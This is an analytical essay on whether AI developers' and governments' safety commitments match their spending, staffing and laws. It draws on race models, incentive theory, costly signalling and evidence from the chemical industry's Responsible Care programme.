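# Stated and actual priorities in AI: how safety commitments by companies and governments compare with their money, staff and laws

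## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments that regulate them say that safety is a priority. Critics reply that the companies' money, staff and computing power go mostly to making AI more powerful, and that the talk of safety brings good publicity or prevents stricter laws. The dispute matters because many of the limits on advanced AI are promises that no court will enforce.

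Most of the companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train AI models that are among or close to the most capable available at the time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

Training, studying and running AI models all require processing power, known as compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a developer's compute into three uses: serving customers, capability work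 and safety work. Serving customers includes answering their questions and writing their code. Capability work aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Safety work aims to reduce the harm AI systems might do, and ranges from safeguards against misuse to research on keeping systems under human control. All three compete for the same chips. The safety share is the fraction of an organisation's compute, staff or money that goes to safety work.

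### The forms a safety statement takes

Some safety statements commit a company to almost nothing. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, writes on its website that "we're working to ensure AI benefits everyone". It is hard to think of anything the company could do that would plainly contradict this, and the same is true of most speeches. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses mission statements like Google DeepMind's alongside private companies' incentive to beat their competitors.

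A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct with no legal penalty for breaking it. In 2023 the White House obtained eight such commitments from 15 AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) summarises them as promises to ensure that products are safe before release, to secure the companies' models, and to earn public trust, partly by reporting on the models' capabilities and safety. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Some of the measures that companies list as voluntary commitments are easy to check. For example, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* includes a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws, and an email address for safety reports.

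Safety frameworks are more specific. In them, a company publishes its rules for testing models for severe risks and for what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model could give a beginner real help in making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until certain safeguards work. Only a law adds a penalty for breaking such rules. Governments also make safety statements and run safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

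On 29 September 2026 the White House presented an executive order and an Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia as attending the meeting, and reports that Washington was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. According to Gan, the signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend). Each company is to have staff who check that its controls work, outside auditors who review those controls, and a board committee that oversees the findings. The accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

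Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

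### From ethics washing to safetywashing

Critics sometimes claim that investment goes to making AI more powerful, while concern about harm shows up in rules and in promises about rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an academic paper, argues that competing AI firms mostly appear to be waiting to deal with catastrophic risks until they arrive, and that their managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* adds the charge that companies spent 2023 professing deep concern about safety and support for regulation, but did not stick to that position.

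The slogan's claim about regulation is open to dispute. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that since 2022 many policymakers have embraced the idea that removing safety oversight will make their country secure by helping it dominate AI. If Abiri is right, what governments say can also differ from what they do.

People first raised this suspicion about "ethics", before today's safety frameworks existed. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) complained that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. He called this "ethics-washing" and credited the term to Chris Marsden's talk in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, though someone may well have used it earlier.

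In slides for the European Parliament, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019) defined ethics-washing more exactly, as cultivating ethical debate to delay, prevent or replace regulation. He sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies and four were philosophers. Metzinger thought that industry had dominated the guidelines and that they no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines, but also that they were much better than anything China or the United States had. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared his disappointment. The two had worked together on passages that the group left out.

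Companies talked more about safety than about ethics. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024, the peak year for both, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" seven times. Critics changed the name of their accusation to match, calling it "safetywashing". People in AI ethics recall hearing the term around 2018, and online forums about AI risk later took it up on the model of "greenwashing", the word for companies exaggerating their care for the environment.

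In the broad sense, safetywashing means presenting work or conduct as a contribution to safety when it contributes little or nothing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for techniques that pass as safety research although they improve a system's safety no more than its other properties.

These definitions amount to different accusations. Metzinger's includes a purpose, to hold off regulation, while Ren and colleagues' does not, so even a sincere researcher could fit it. Wilfley and colleagues describe ethics-washing as ethics that has become a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint, which covers both the purpose of the words and their failure to bind anyone.

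### Three claims in one

It helps to pull the charge apart into three claims:

- The resource claim: most of a developer's resources go to capability work, and few go to safety work.
- The conduct claim: safety statements do not change what the people who make them do.
- The motive claim: companies and governments make the statements for the sake of reputation, to please the public or to put off legislators, and not because they mean to act on them.

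The resource claim can be true while the other two are false. An invented company, Northmere, puts 60 percent of its compute into capability work, 36 percent into serving customers and 4 percent into safety work. It has a published rule against releasing any model from which testers can still extract instructions for making a nerve agent. When its newest model fails the test, Northmere delays the release for five months to fix the safeguards and loses its largest customer to a rival. The founders had written the rule for internal use and followed it for two years before anyone outside the company heard of it. Northmere spends fifteen times as much compute on capability as on safety, yet its rule changed its conduct, and the founders did not write it for show.

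The other combinations are also possible. A company could give a third of its compute to safety research, publish the papers, and then launch a product in the week its own researchers report a dangerous flaw. A promise made for publicity could later bind the company if staff or customers hold the company to it. And a company could fail to keep a sincere promise because a rival is about to overtake it, a situation economists have modelled formally.

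Some of the confusion arises because "priority" can mean either what gets the most money or what comes first when goals conflict. An airline spends far more on fuel than on inspections, but a failed inspection can still ground a plane. Similarly, a company that calls safety its priority may only mean that it will delay a launch when safety requires it. The company's budget can't refute that claim, because the claim is about how the company acts, not how much it spends.

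### Why a low safety share proves little

Nobody has established what the right safety share is. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), whose author would like the share to be very high, acknowledges that the question is not easy. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to align superintelligent AI, and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Metzinger wanted 12.5 percent of investment to go to a European ethics hub and a university network. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests a legal minimum of perhaps 5 percent of compute at first and 25 percent later, and offers both numbers as examples.

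These fractions have different denominators, so they cannot be ranked without more information. The choice of denominator matters a good deal. Gan's model starts from an assumed compute split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Safety therefore gets 5 percent of all compute but about 9 percent of research compute. Total compute also doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a safety team with a constant share has twice as much compute after six months.

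Some work serves both safety and capability. A model that follows its users' wishes more faithfully may be less likely to do something harmful, and it is certainly a better product. Ren and colleagues tried to measure the overlap by computing a general capability score for 26 chat models from a dozen standard tests, then checking whether the models with higher scores also did better on tests that researchers associate with safety. Researchers have used one of these, MT-Bench, which grades a model's answers to 80 questions, as a test of alignment. Its correlation with general capability was 78.7 percent, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40 percent as low. A developer could therefore raise its MT-Bench score just by training a larger model and report the gain as progress on alignment. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, which makes safety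 work hard to count even for someone inside the company.

Greenwashing is easier to judge than safety-washing. A commenter on the forum post *Beware safety-washing* points out that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The same uncertainty makes governments hard to judge. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* found no agreed definition of adequate regulation, which makes claims of a widening gap between AI and the law rather vague.

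If a company has promised to devote a specific share of its resources to safety, a low share is informative because it can be compared with the promise. A falling share is also informative if the definition of safety work has stayed the same.

### What would count for and against each claim

The resource claim is the simplest to test, in principle. The test needs a breakdown of a company's compute, payroll or spending into serving customers, capability and safety, with one definition of safety throughout. The claim holds for that company if capability still gets many times more than safety even when every doubtful project is counted as safety, and it fails if the two are roughly equal. A huge total budget is not evidence either way, because some of the money pays for serving customers.

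The conduct claim is best tested when keeping a promise becomes inconvenient. It counts in favour of the claim if a developer crosses its own danger threshold and carries on, or loosens a rule shortly before the rule would have stopped a release. Sociologists use the term decoupling for a lasting separation between an organisation's formal policies and its daily practice. A delayed release or an abandoned contract counts against the claim if the rule caused the decision. A kept promise may not be evidence either way, because a company that would have run a bug bounty programme anyway has not changed its conduct by promising one. The useful comparison is therefore with similar companies that promised nothing, or with the same company before it promised.

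Some statements make it easier for outsiders to catch a breach. Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for telling "thick" commitments from "thin" ones, including independent outside oversight, openness about how decisions were made, and a clear account of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. The September 2026 accord meets the oversight criterion on paper because it provides for independent auditors, but that doesn't show whether the auditors will change anything.

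Motive is the hardest to establish, because a sincere company and an insincere one can publish the same sentence. Internal messages in which executives discuss a commitment purely as publicity would be evidence of insincerity. So would private lobbying against a law that would make the company's own public promise binding, although the company might think the law badly drafted. The best evidence of sincerity is a costly signal, an act that an insincere actor would find too expensive to copy. Northmere's five-month delay is one, unless its lawyers had warned that an early release would bring a ruinous lawsuit. People within a company may also back the same policy for different reasons. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) described how critics of ethics washing can end up dismissing ethics itself. The equivalent error here would be to treat every safety statement as insincere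 because some are.

### Kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | Claims it bears on | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary promises in other industries | Conduct | Those industries had different products, rivals and laws |
| Audits of companies' promises | Conduct | Outside auditors see mainly what the company publishes |
| Successive versions of written commitments | Conduct, motive | New wording is not yet new conduct |
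| Counts of compute, staff and publications | Resources | The result depends on what the counter calls safety |
| Financial filings and investors' behaviour | Resources, motive | Accounts have no standard line for safety |
| Insiders' testimony and internal records | Conduct, motive | Witnesses have interests, and someone chose which documents to release |
| Costs that companies bear for caution | Conduct, motive | Caution can also be good business |
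| Government speeches, budgets and laws | All three, for governments | A government can pass a law and not enforce it |
| Lobbying and election spending | Motive | A company can oppose a bill for several reasons |

A simple count of publications can mislead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by topic. The stated main fault of this method is that it counts every item equally, although a post on a company's front page is quite different from an entry in an index of papers. The difficulty with audits is access. Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, have worked on how independent reviewers could check whether developers keep to their own safety frameworks, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*. If given access, such reviewers could examine test results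 and release decisions that the public never sees.

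## Why theory expects words and resources to diverge

Economists and sociologists have described several ways in which an organisation's use of resources can differ from what it says, most of them without AI in mind. But economists also have good reasons to expect companies to look after safety because it is profitable.

### The race to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with all values equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

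A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both choose total safety, each wins half the time and its wins always go well, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and 90 percent of those wins go well, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive to lower its safety.

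To find where teams stop cutting safety, suppose all teams have settled on the same safety level s and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Its own win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so turning a rival's win into its own is worth se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
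- The team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. With n teams and enmity e, this happens when se/μ = 1/n, so they choose a safety level of s = μ/(ne), or total safety if μ/(ne) exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity brings two teams back to total safety but raises five teams only to s = 0.4. A larger μ also leads teams to choose more safety, because differences in skill then decide the race and a small cut in safety gains little.

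At s = 0.5, each of the two teams expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would expect at total safety, and neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Both could therefore sincerely say in public that everyone should take every precaution. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) warned that competitive pressure could likewise cause AI companies to under-invest in safety.

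In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes fewer precautions the narrower its lead. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. At μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster in both cases is two in three with two teams and five in six with five. This complicates the case for more disclosure by companies, though the model covers only knowledge about capability, not about how careful each team is being.

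The model has a finish line and a single winner, and it leaves out the customers, courts and employees who might punish a careless team. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that being first may not be worth much, since a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and faces clearer rules. They also think the race may have no end, with companies trying only to stay ahead of each other. In the model, s is a level of precaution, so an s of 0.2 does not mean that a team spends 20 percent of its compute on safety.

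### Newer models of the race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to top speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than top speed, that neither firm controls. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge.

The firms can keep racing forever if the danger is low, but not if it is high enough. They are more likely to hold back if they are patient or if safety progresses faster. But when the danger grows in proportion to how far ahead the leader is, racing can remain an equilibrium (a state that neither firm would abandon on its own) even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

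*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also notes Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, probably because the teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut safety precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose repeatedly, and a firm can hold back on condition that the other does the same, which works only if it can see what the other is doing. Real companies are probably closer to the repeated case, at least as long as no one expects a single AI model to end the contest.

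*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. It models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. A state that is ahead may pause while it has the advantage, but one that is behind may cut corners on safety to catch up. Human players seemed to do the same in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), choosing the unsafe option more often when they were losing.

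Some of these models do not address how companies divide their resources. Fudenberg and Koh take the growth of safety knowledge as given, and so does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which lists this among its limitations. Firms in such models decide how fast to go, not how much to spend on safety, so the results are more relevant to pauses than to safety's share of resources.

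*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) lets rivals choose a level of alignment and concludes that they cut it to the minimum. Each side's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple ψ of its opponent's, and alignment slows capability growth. Because the payoff doesn't include safety, a side would cut alignment to the minimum even if ψ were zero and it had no rival, so the formula already assumes most of the conclusion.

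*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is more useful here because it splits the incentive to hurry into three parts. The first is ordinary impatience, which a company with no competitors would feel too. The second is that a disaster harms others besides the company that risks it. The third is competition, the wish to take the prize before a rival does. An agreement among companies could weaken competition but not impatience. The paper also cites a 2026 result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that comes closest to the resource claim. They find that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

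### Rewarding what a benchmark can measure

Managers in a race cut safety knowingly, but a reward scheme can lead to the same cuts without anyone deciding on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies an employer who gives a worker several duties but can measure only some of them. It gives the example of teachers' pay. Critics argue that if pay depends on pupils' test scores, teachers will drill the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

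A worker has limited time and spends each hour where it earns the most. If raising a benchmark score earns a bonus and looking for dangerous behaviour earns nothing, the worker will spend the time on the benchmark. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a fair amount of work without any bonus and will divide their time as the employer asks, so under a flat salary both the measured and the unmeasured duty get done. They prove that if the unmeasured duty is essential and the two compete fully for the worker's time, the best bonus for the measured duty is zero.

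In a milder case, each duty takes only some time from the other. Suppose that Northmere, the invented company from earlier, values another hour of capability work at $1,000 and another hour of safety work at $800. It can measure capability work exactly with benchmarks but has no measure of safety work. Each extra hour on capability takes half an hour from safety, which costs the company $400, so the best bonus for capability work is $600 an hour rather than $1,000. If an hour of safety work were worth more than $2,000, Northmere would do best to penalise benchmark gains.

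If work on one duty instead makes the other easier, the employer should pay a larger bonus for the measured duty than it otherwise would. Research that makes a model follow instructions better may be an example.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is for the employer to give the measurable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else, with weaker ones. For an AI company, that means a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on benchmarks. But somebody still has to divide the compute between the two teams, and if that person's bonus depends on benchmarks or sales, they have the same incentive to favor measurable work over safety.

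Some evidence suggests that employers behave as the theory expects. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies, which used both their own salespeople and independent sales agents. The best predictor of a company using its own salespeople was how hard it was to measure each person's sales.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume an employer who wants both duties done, so their theory explains less if the employer doesn't care about safety. The theory also depends on safety being hard to measure, so better safety tests would weaken the effect. Many current tests would not, since Ren and colleagues found that some popular ones mostly track general capability. A bonus for high scores on those tests would be another bonus for capability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that racing will make safety even harder to measure, as AI systems come to do more than people can check.

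### Policies for show and policies without effect

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why so many organisations have departments and procedures that seem to have little to do with their daily work. They argued that society comes to regard certain structures as proper, and organisations adopt them to appear legitimate. Legitimacy brings money and support, whether or not the structures do anything useful. In one of their examples, organisations adopt safety programmes as safety becomes an issue and professions form around it.

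These structures can get in the way of the work. A general rule may suit a particular case badly, and inspectors may find that nobody follows it. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations therefore decouple the structure from the work by keeping goals vague, leaving decisions to professionals, and turning inspection into a ceremony. In their example, hospitals count patients treated and try to ignore cure rates. An AI company might likewise report how many tests it ran but not how many dangerous behaviours the tests missed.

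Words and resources can diverge without cynicism. Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence people show in such structures is "in no way fraudulent", and that those who believe in them often work hard behind the scenes to make things run. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, used 359 interviews to study 17 multinationals and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some did it on purpose, while in others it emerged from local decisions that no one coordinated. A gap between a safety framework and what engineers do is therefore poor evidence of motive by itself.

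Decoupling should be weakest where outsiders can easily judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, and a government can condemn it, but it is much harder to show that a school has taught its pupils badly. Frontier developers do both kinds of work. Customers find out within days whether a new model writes good code, but few people outside the company can tell whether its tests for dangerous abilities are any good. Formal policy and daily work should therefore match closely in capability work and less closely in safety work. Meyer and Rowan also expect organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper but differ considerably in practice, which readers can check when comparing safety frameworks.

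*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that this familiar gap between policy and practice has drawn attention away from a more common one between means and ends. An organisation may carry out its policy fully without achieving the policy's purpose. Northmere could run every test in its safety framework, on time and with full staff, but use questions that can't detect the abilities it is worried about. The conduct claim would then be false, because the promise changed what the company does, but the public would be no safer.

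Bromley and Powell expect this kind of gap to make organisations more complicated, keep them in constant reform and divert resources from their core goals. A growing safety department could therefore be a symptom of the problem. Decoupling fits almost any gap once someone has found one, which weakens it as an explanation. It is more convincing when researchers use it to predict where gaps will appear.

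### When a pledge is informative

Outsiders therefore have to try to tell a sincere company from an insincere one. The economist Michael Spence and the political scientist James Fearon developed the standard answer, which is to look at what a company gives up by making a statement. A company benefits from being believed, through contracts, goodwill or lighter regulation. Outsiders can learn something from a pledge only if a sincere company would lose less by making it than it would gain from being believed, while an insincere company would lose more than it would gain.

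Suppose Northmere is deciding whether to pledge to wait for outside testers before each release, and being believed is worth $100 million to it. If Northmere is sincere, it would have waited most of the time anyway, so the pledge costs it only $30 million. If it is insincere, waiting would cost it $250 million in lost sales. So as long as Northmere has to keep its word, it will make the pledge only if it is sincere.

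But an insincere Northmere can make the pledge and break it. If it has a one in five chance of exposure, and exposure would cost it $200 million, breaking the pledge costs it $40 million on average, so the pledge is still well worth making. Both kinds of company would then make the pledge, and the public learns nothing from it. Auditors could make the pledge informative again by raising the chance of exposure above one in two. This is the main reason to care whether the auditors in the September 2026 accord are independent.

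*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the scheme to AI. The examples below are CSET's.

| Type of cost | How it works | Example in AI | How it can fail with a company |
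| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | The cost comes later, and only if the sender breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Nobody notices the breach |
| Sunk | The sender pays at once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | A rich insincere company pays too |
| Installment | The sender pays over time, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems | The company stops paying |
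| Reducible | The sender pays at once and can earn some of it back by its later conduct | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily | The investment would have paid for itself anyway |

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender would lose something by backing down. This definition fits tying hands well, but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. The difference matters because most voluntary commitments by AI companies are attempts to tie hands, whereas a new safety laboratory is mostly a sunk cost, and the company remains free to ignore its findings.

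Quek tested the four types in experiments on how people judge threats and promises between states. All four made the sender more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more doubtful about signals where powerful AI is at stake. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs are a poor signal because an aggressive state gains even more from being trusted than a restrained one does, so it would willingly bear the same costs. They add that the eventual gain from breaking the promise may be so large that no present sacrifice outweighs it, and that the people in charge may be replaced or change their minds.

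Both problems also apply to a company that makes promises about a much stronger model it hopes to build in three years. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising, such as assets held in escrow that a state would forfeit by breaking its commitment. A company could also put money in escrow, though the sum would have to be large relative to the profits from an early release.

This is hard to apply to a real company because outsiders have to guess the costs. They rarely know how much a delay reduced sales.

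### The case that safety pays

Economists who study product safety would find much of this too pessimistic. Askell and two colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, explain why companies in most industries make safe products without anyone appealing to their conscience. Customers who can recognize a dangerous product won't buy it, or will pay less for it. A company that sells it anyway loses its reputation and therefore future sales. Injured people sue, and regulators respond with burdensome rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for decades has to take all of this into account.

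On this view, much safety work is simply work on product quality. A business that wants an AI agent to handle its accounts will not choose one that invents invoices, and it may well pay more for one that asks before moving money. The developer that makes the more trustworthy agent gains customers, so safety work and capability work both help sales. Whether customers do pay more is an empirical question, but the idea is plausible.

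Employees can also push companies towards caution. Askell and colleagues note that people at technology companies have shown they care a great deal about the social effects of what they build. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. If enough of them refuse to join a reckless company, or ask for higher pay to do so, recklessness becomes expensive. Companies also have motives besides profit, and Askell and colleagues think these nearly always favour caution. They warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can lead them to care only about profit.

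Getting to market early is valuable in the drug industry too, yet medicines are far safer than they would be if racing always ruined safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, lawsuits and market pressure, which have made drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures and so raised the minimum level of safety that competition can push them to. The pressure to cut corners is real, but how much it reduces safety depends on institutions that the race model leaves out.

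This theory implies that a company's safety spending is real and would continue even if no one were watching. The safety share need not be large, because a company that follows the theory spends on safety only until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere, and that point might come at 5 percent of compute or at 30.

### Which harms a company has reason to prevent

Customers will pay to avoid harms that they can foresee and that fall on themselves. Examples include an AI coding tool deleting a client's database, a model leaking a law firm's files, and a shop's chatbot insulting shoppers. In each case the buyer suffers the loss, soon learns of it, and can switch to a competitor. The market theory should hold fairly well for such harms, and the race may even reduce them, as developers compete to be reliable.

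Other harms fall on people who aren't customers. If someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, the model has done what its user wanted, and the victims are strangers. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that helps courts decide whom to hold before trial, where biases hurt the accused rather than the court that bought it. They also mention lost trust in online sources, a harm spread over so many people and companies that nobody could say whom to sue. Customers have little reason to pay for protection against any of these harms, and may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

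Liability can make a company pay for some of the harm it does to outsiders, as when a pedestrian sues over faulty brakes. A race game shows how strong an incentive to neglect safety liability has to offset. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the game, which it ran with AI models as players. In each round, a company develops either safely, moving one step at a cost, or unsafely, moving one and a half steps but raising its own risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader takes a prize.

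*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* calculates when safety is the more profitable choice for two competing companies. If both are always safe, they earn 59 each. A company that is always unsafe against a safe rival earns 121.6, or nothing if it has a setback, so being safe is more profitable against that rival only when the chance of a setback exceeds 51.5 percent. Between 51.5 and about 92 percent, the companies could settle on either safe or unsafe development, depending on what each expects of the other. Even though the careless company bears the entire loss in this model, which is the most that liability could achieve, the loss must be very likely before it outweighs a big prize.

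Liability is weaker still for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it has. Imagine a developer worth $100 billion whose model has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk, even though society would pay up to $20 billion. Askell and colleagues add that lawsuits and lost customers come too late if a single failure is irreversible.

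A legal minimum can fill the gap only if it is well designed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and the specialist companies that adapt its technology. They share the revenue, and the law may set a minimum for how much they invest in safety. As the title suggests, the concern is that weak rules can backfire. Askell and colleagues add that regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, and that an AI company can move to another country more easily than most companies can.

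The race model and the multitask model should therefore fit best where the harm is rare, large, hard to measure and mostly borne by people other than the developer and its customers. Many of the severe risks in safety frameworks are of this kind. Reputation and recruitment still give companies some reason to prevent such harm, since a company linked to a massacre would lose customers, and its researchers care about strangers even if its customers don't. But a developer could truthfully report a large safety budget while spending most of it on making its models reliable for paying users and very little on protecting anyone else.

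## What voluntary promises achieved in other industries

AI has too few frontier developers for a good comparison between those that made a promise and those that did not, and most of the well-known ones have made much the same promises. The American chemical industry has well over a thousand companies, and the government has collected figures on their plants' toxic emissions since 1987.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

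In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

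*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the programme required. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but each company decided by how much, and it could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider checked their reports. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

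King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

In 1990 members of Responsible Care were dirtier than non-members of the same size and line of business, and over the next six years their scores improved more slowly. King and Lenox also found that non-members' annual cuts in emissions were about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than before the programme, while members' were only about 2 points larger. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen steep cuts and might have credited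 Responsible Care with them.

Companies chose whether to join, which weakens the comparison. Those that found it hard to cut pollution might have joined to deflect criticism, or those already cutting it might have joined to get credit. King and Lenox tried to correct for this by comparing each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant, perhaps because few companies had joined or left. They concluded with some confidence that members did not improve faster than non-members, and more cautiously that the programme might have slowed members' improvement.

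Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt better with self-selection. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, and if Dow joins, its Louisiana plant belongs to a member too. Pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so any difference in Louisiana that goes with such outside pressure is probably due to membership.

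A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. Across all the plants, pollution fell by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of reductions.

The method would fail if lessons from New Jersey helped Dow clean up in Louisiana. The size of the effect also depends on the data. In the earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, the main estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce its members' pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that the program increased it.

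King and Lenox suggest two ways joining could make a company dirtier. If membership makes good and bad companies look alike, outsiders stop pressing the bad ones. Membership also works as a kind of insurance, because a company can argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that the programme improved members' safety. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

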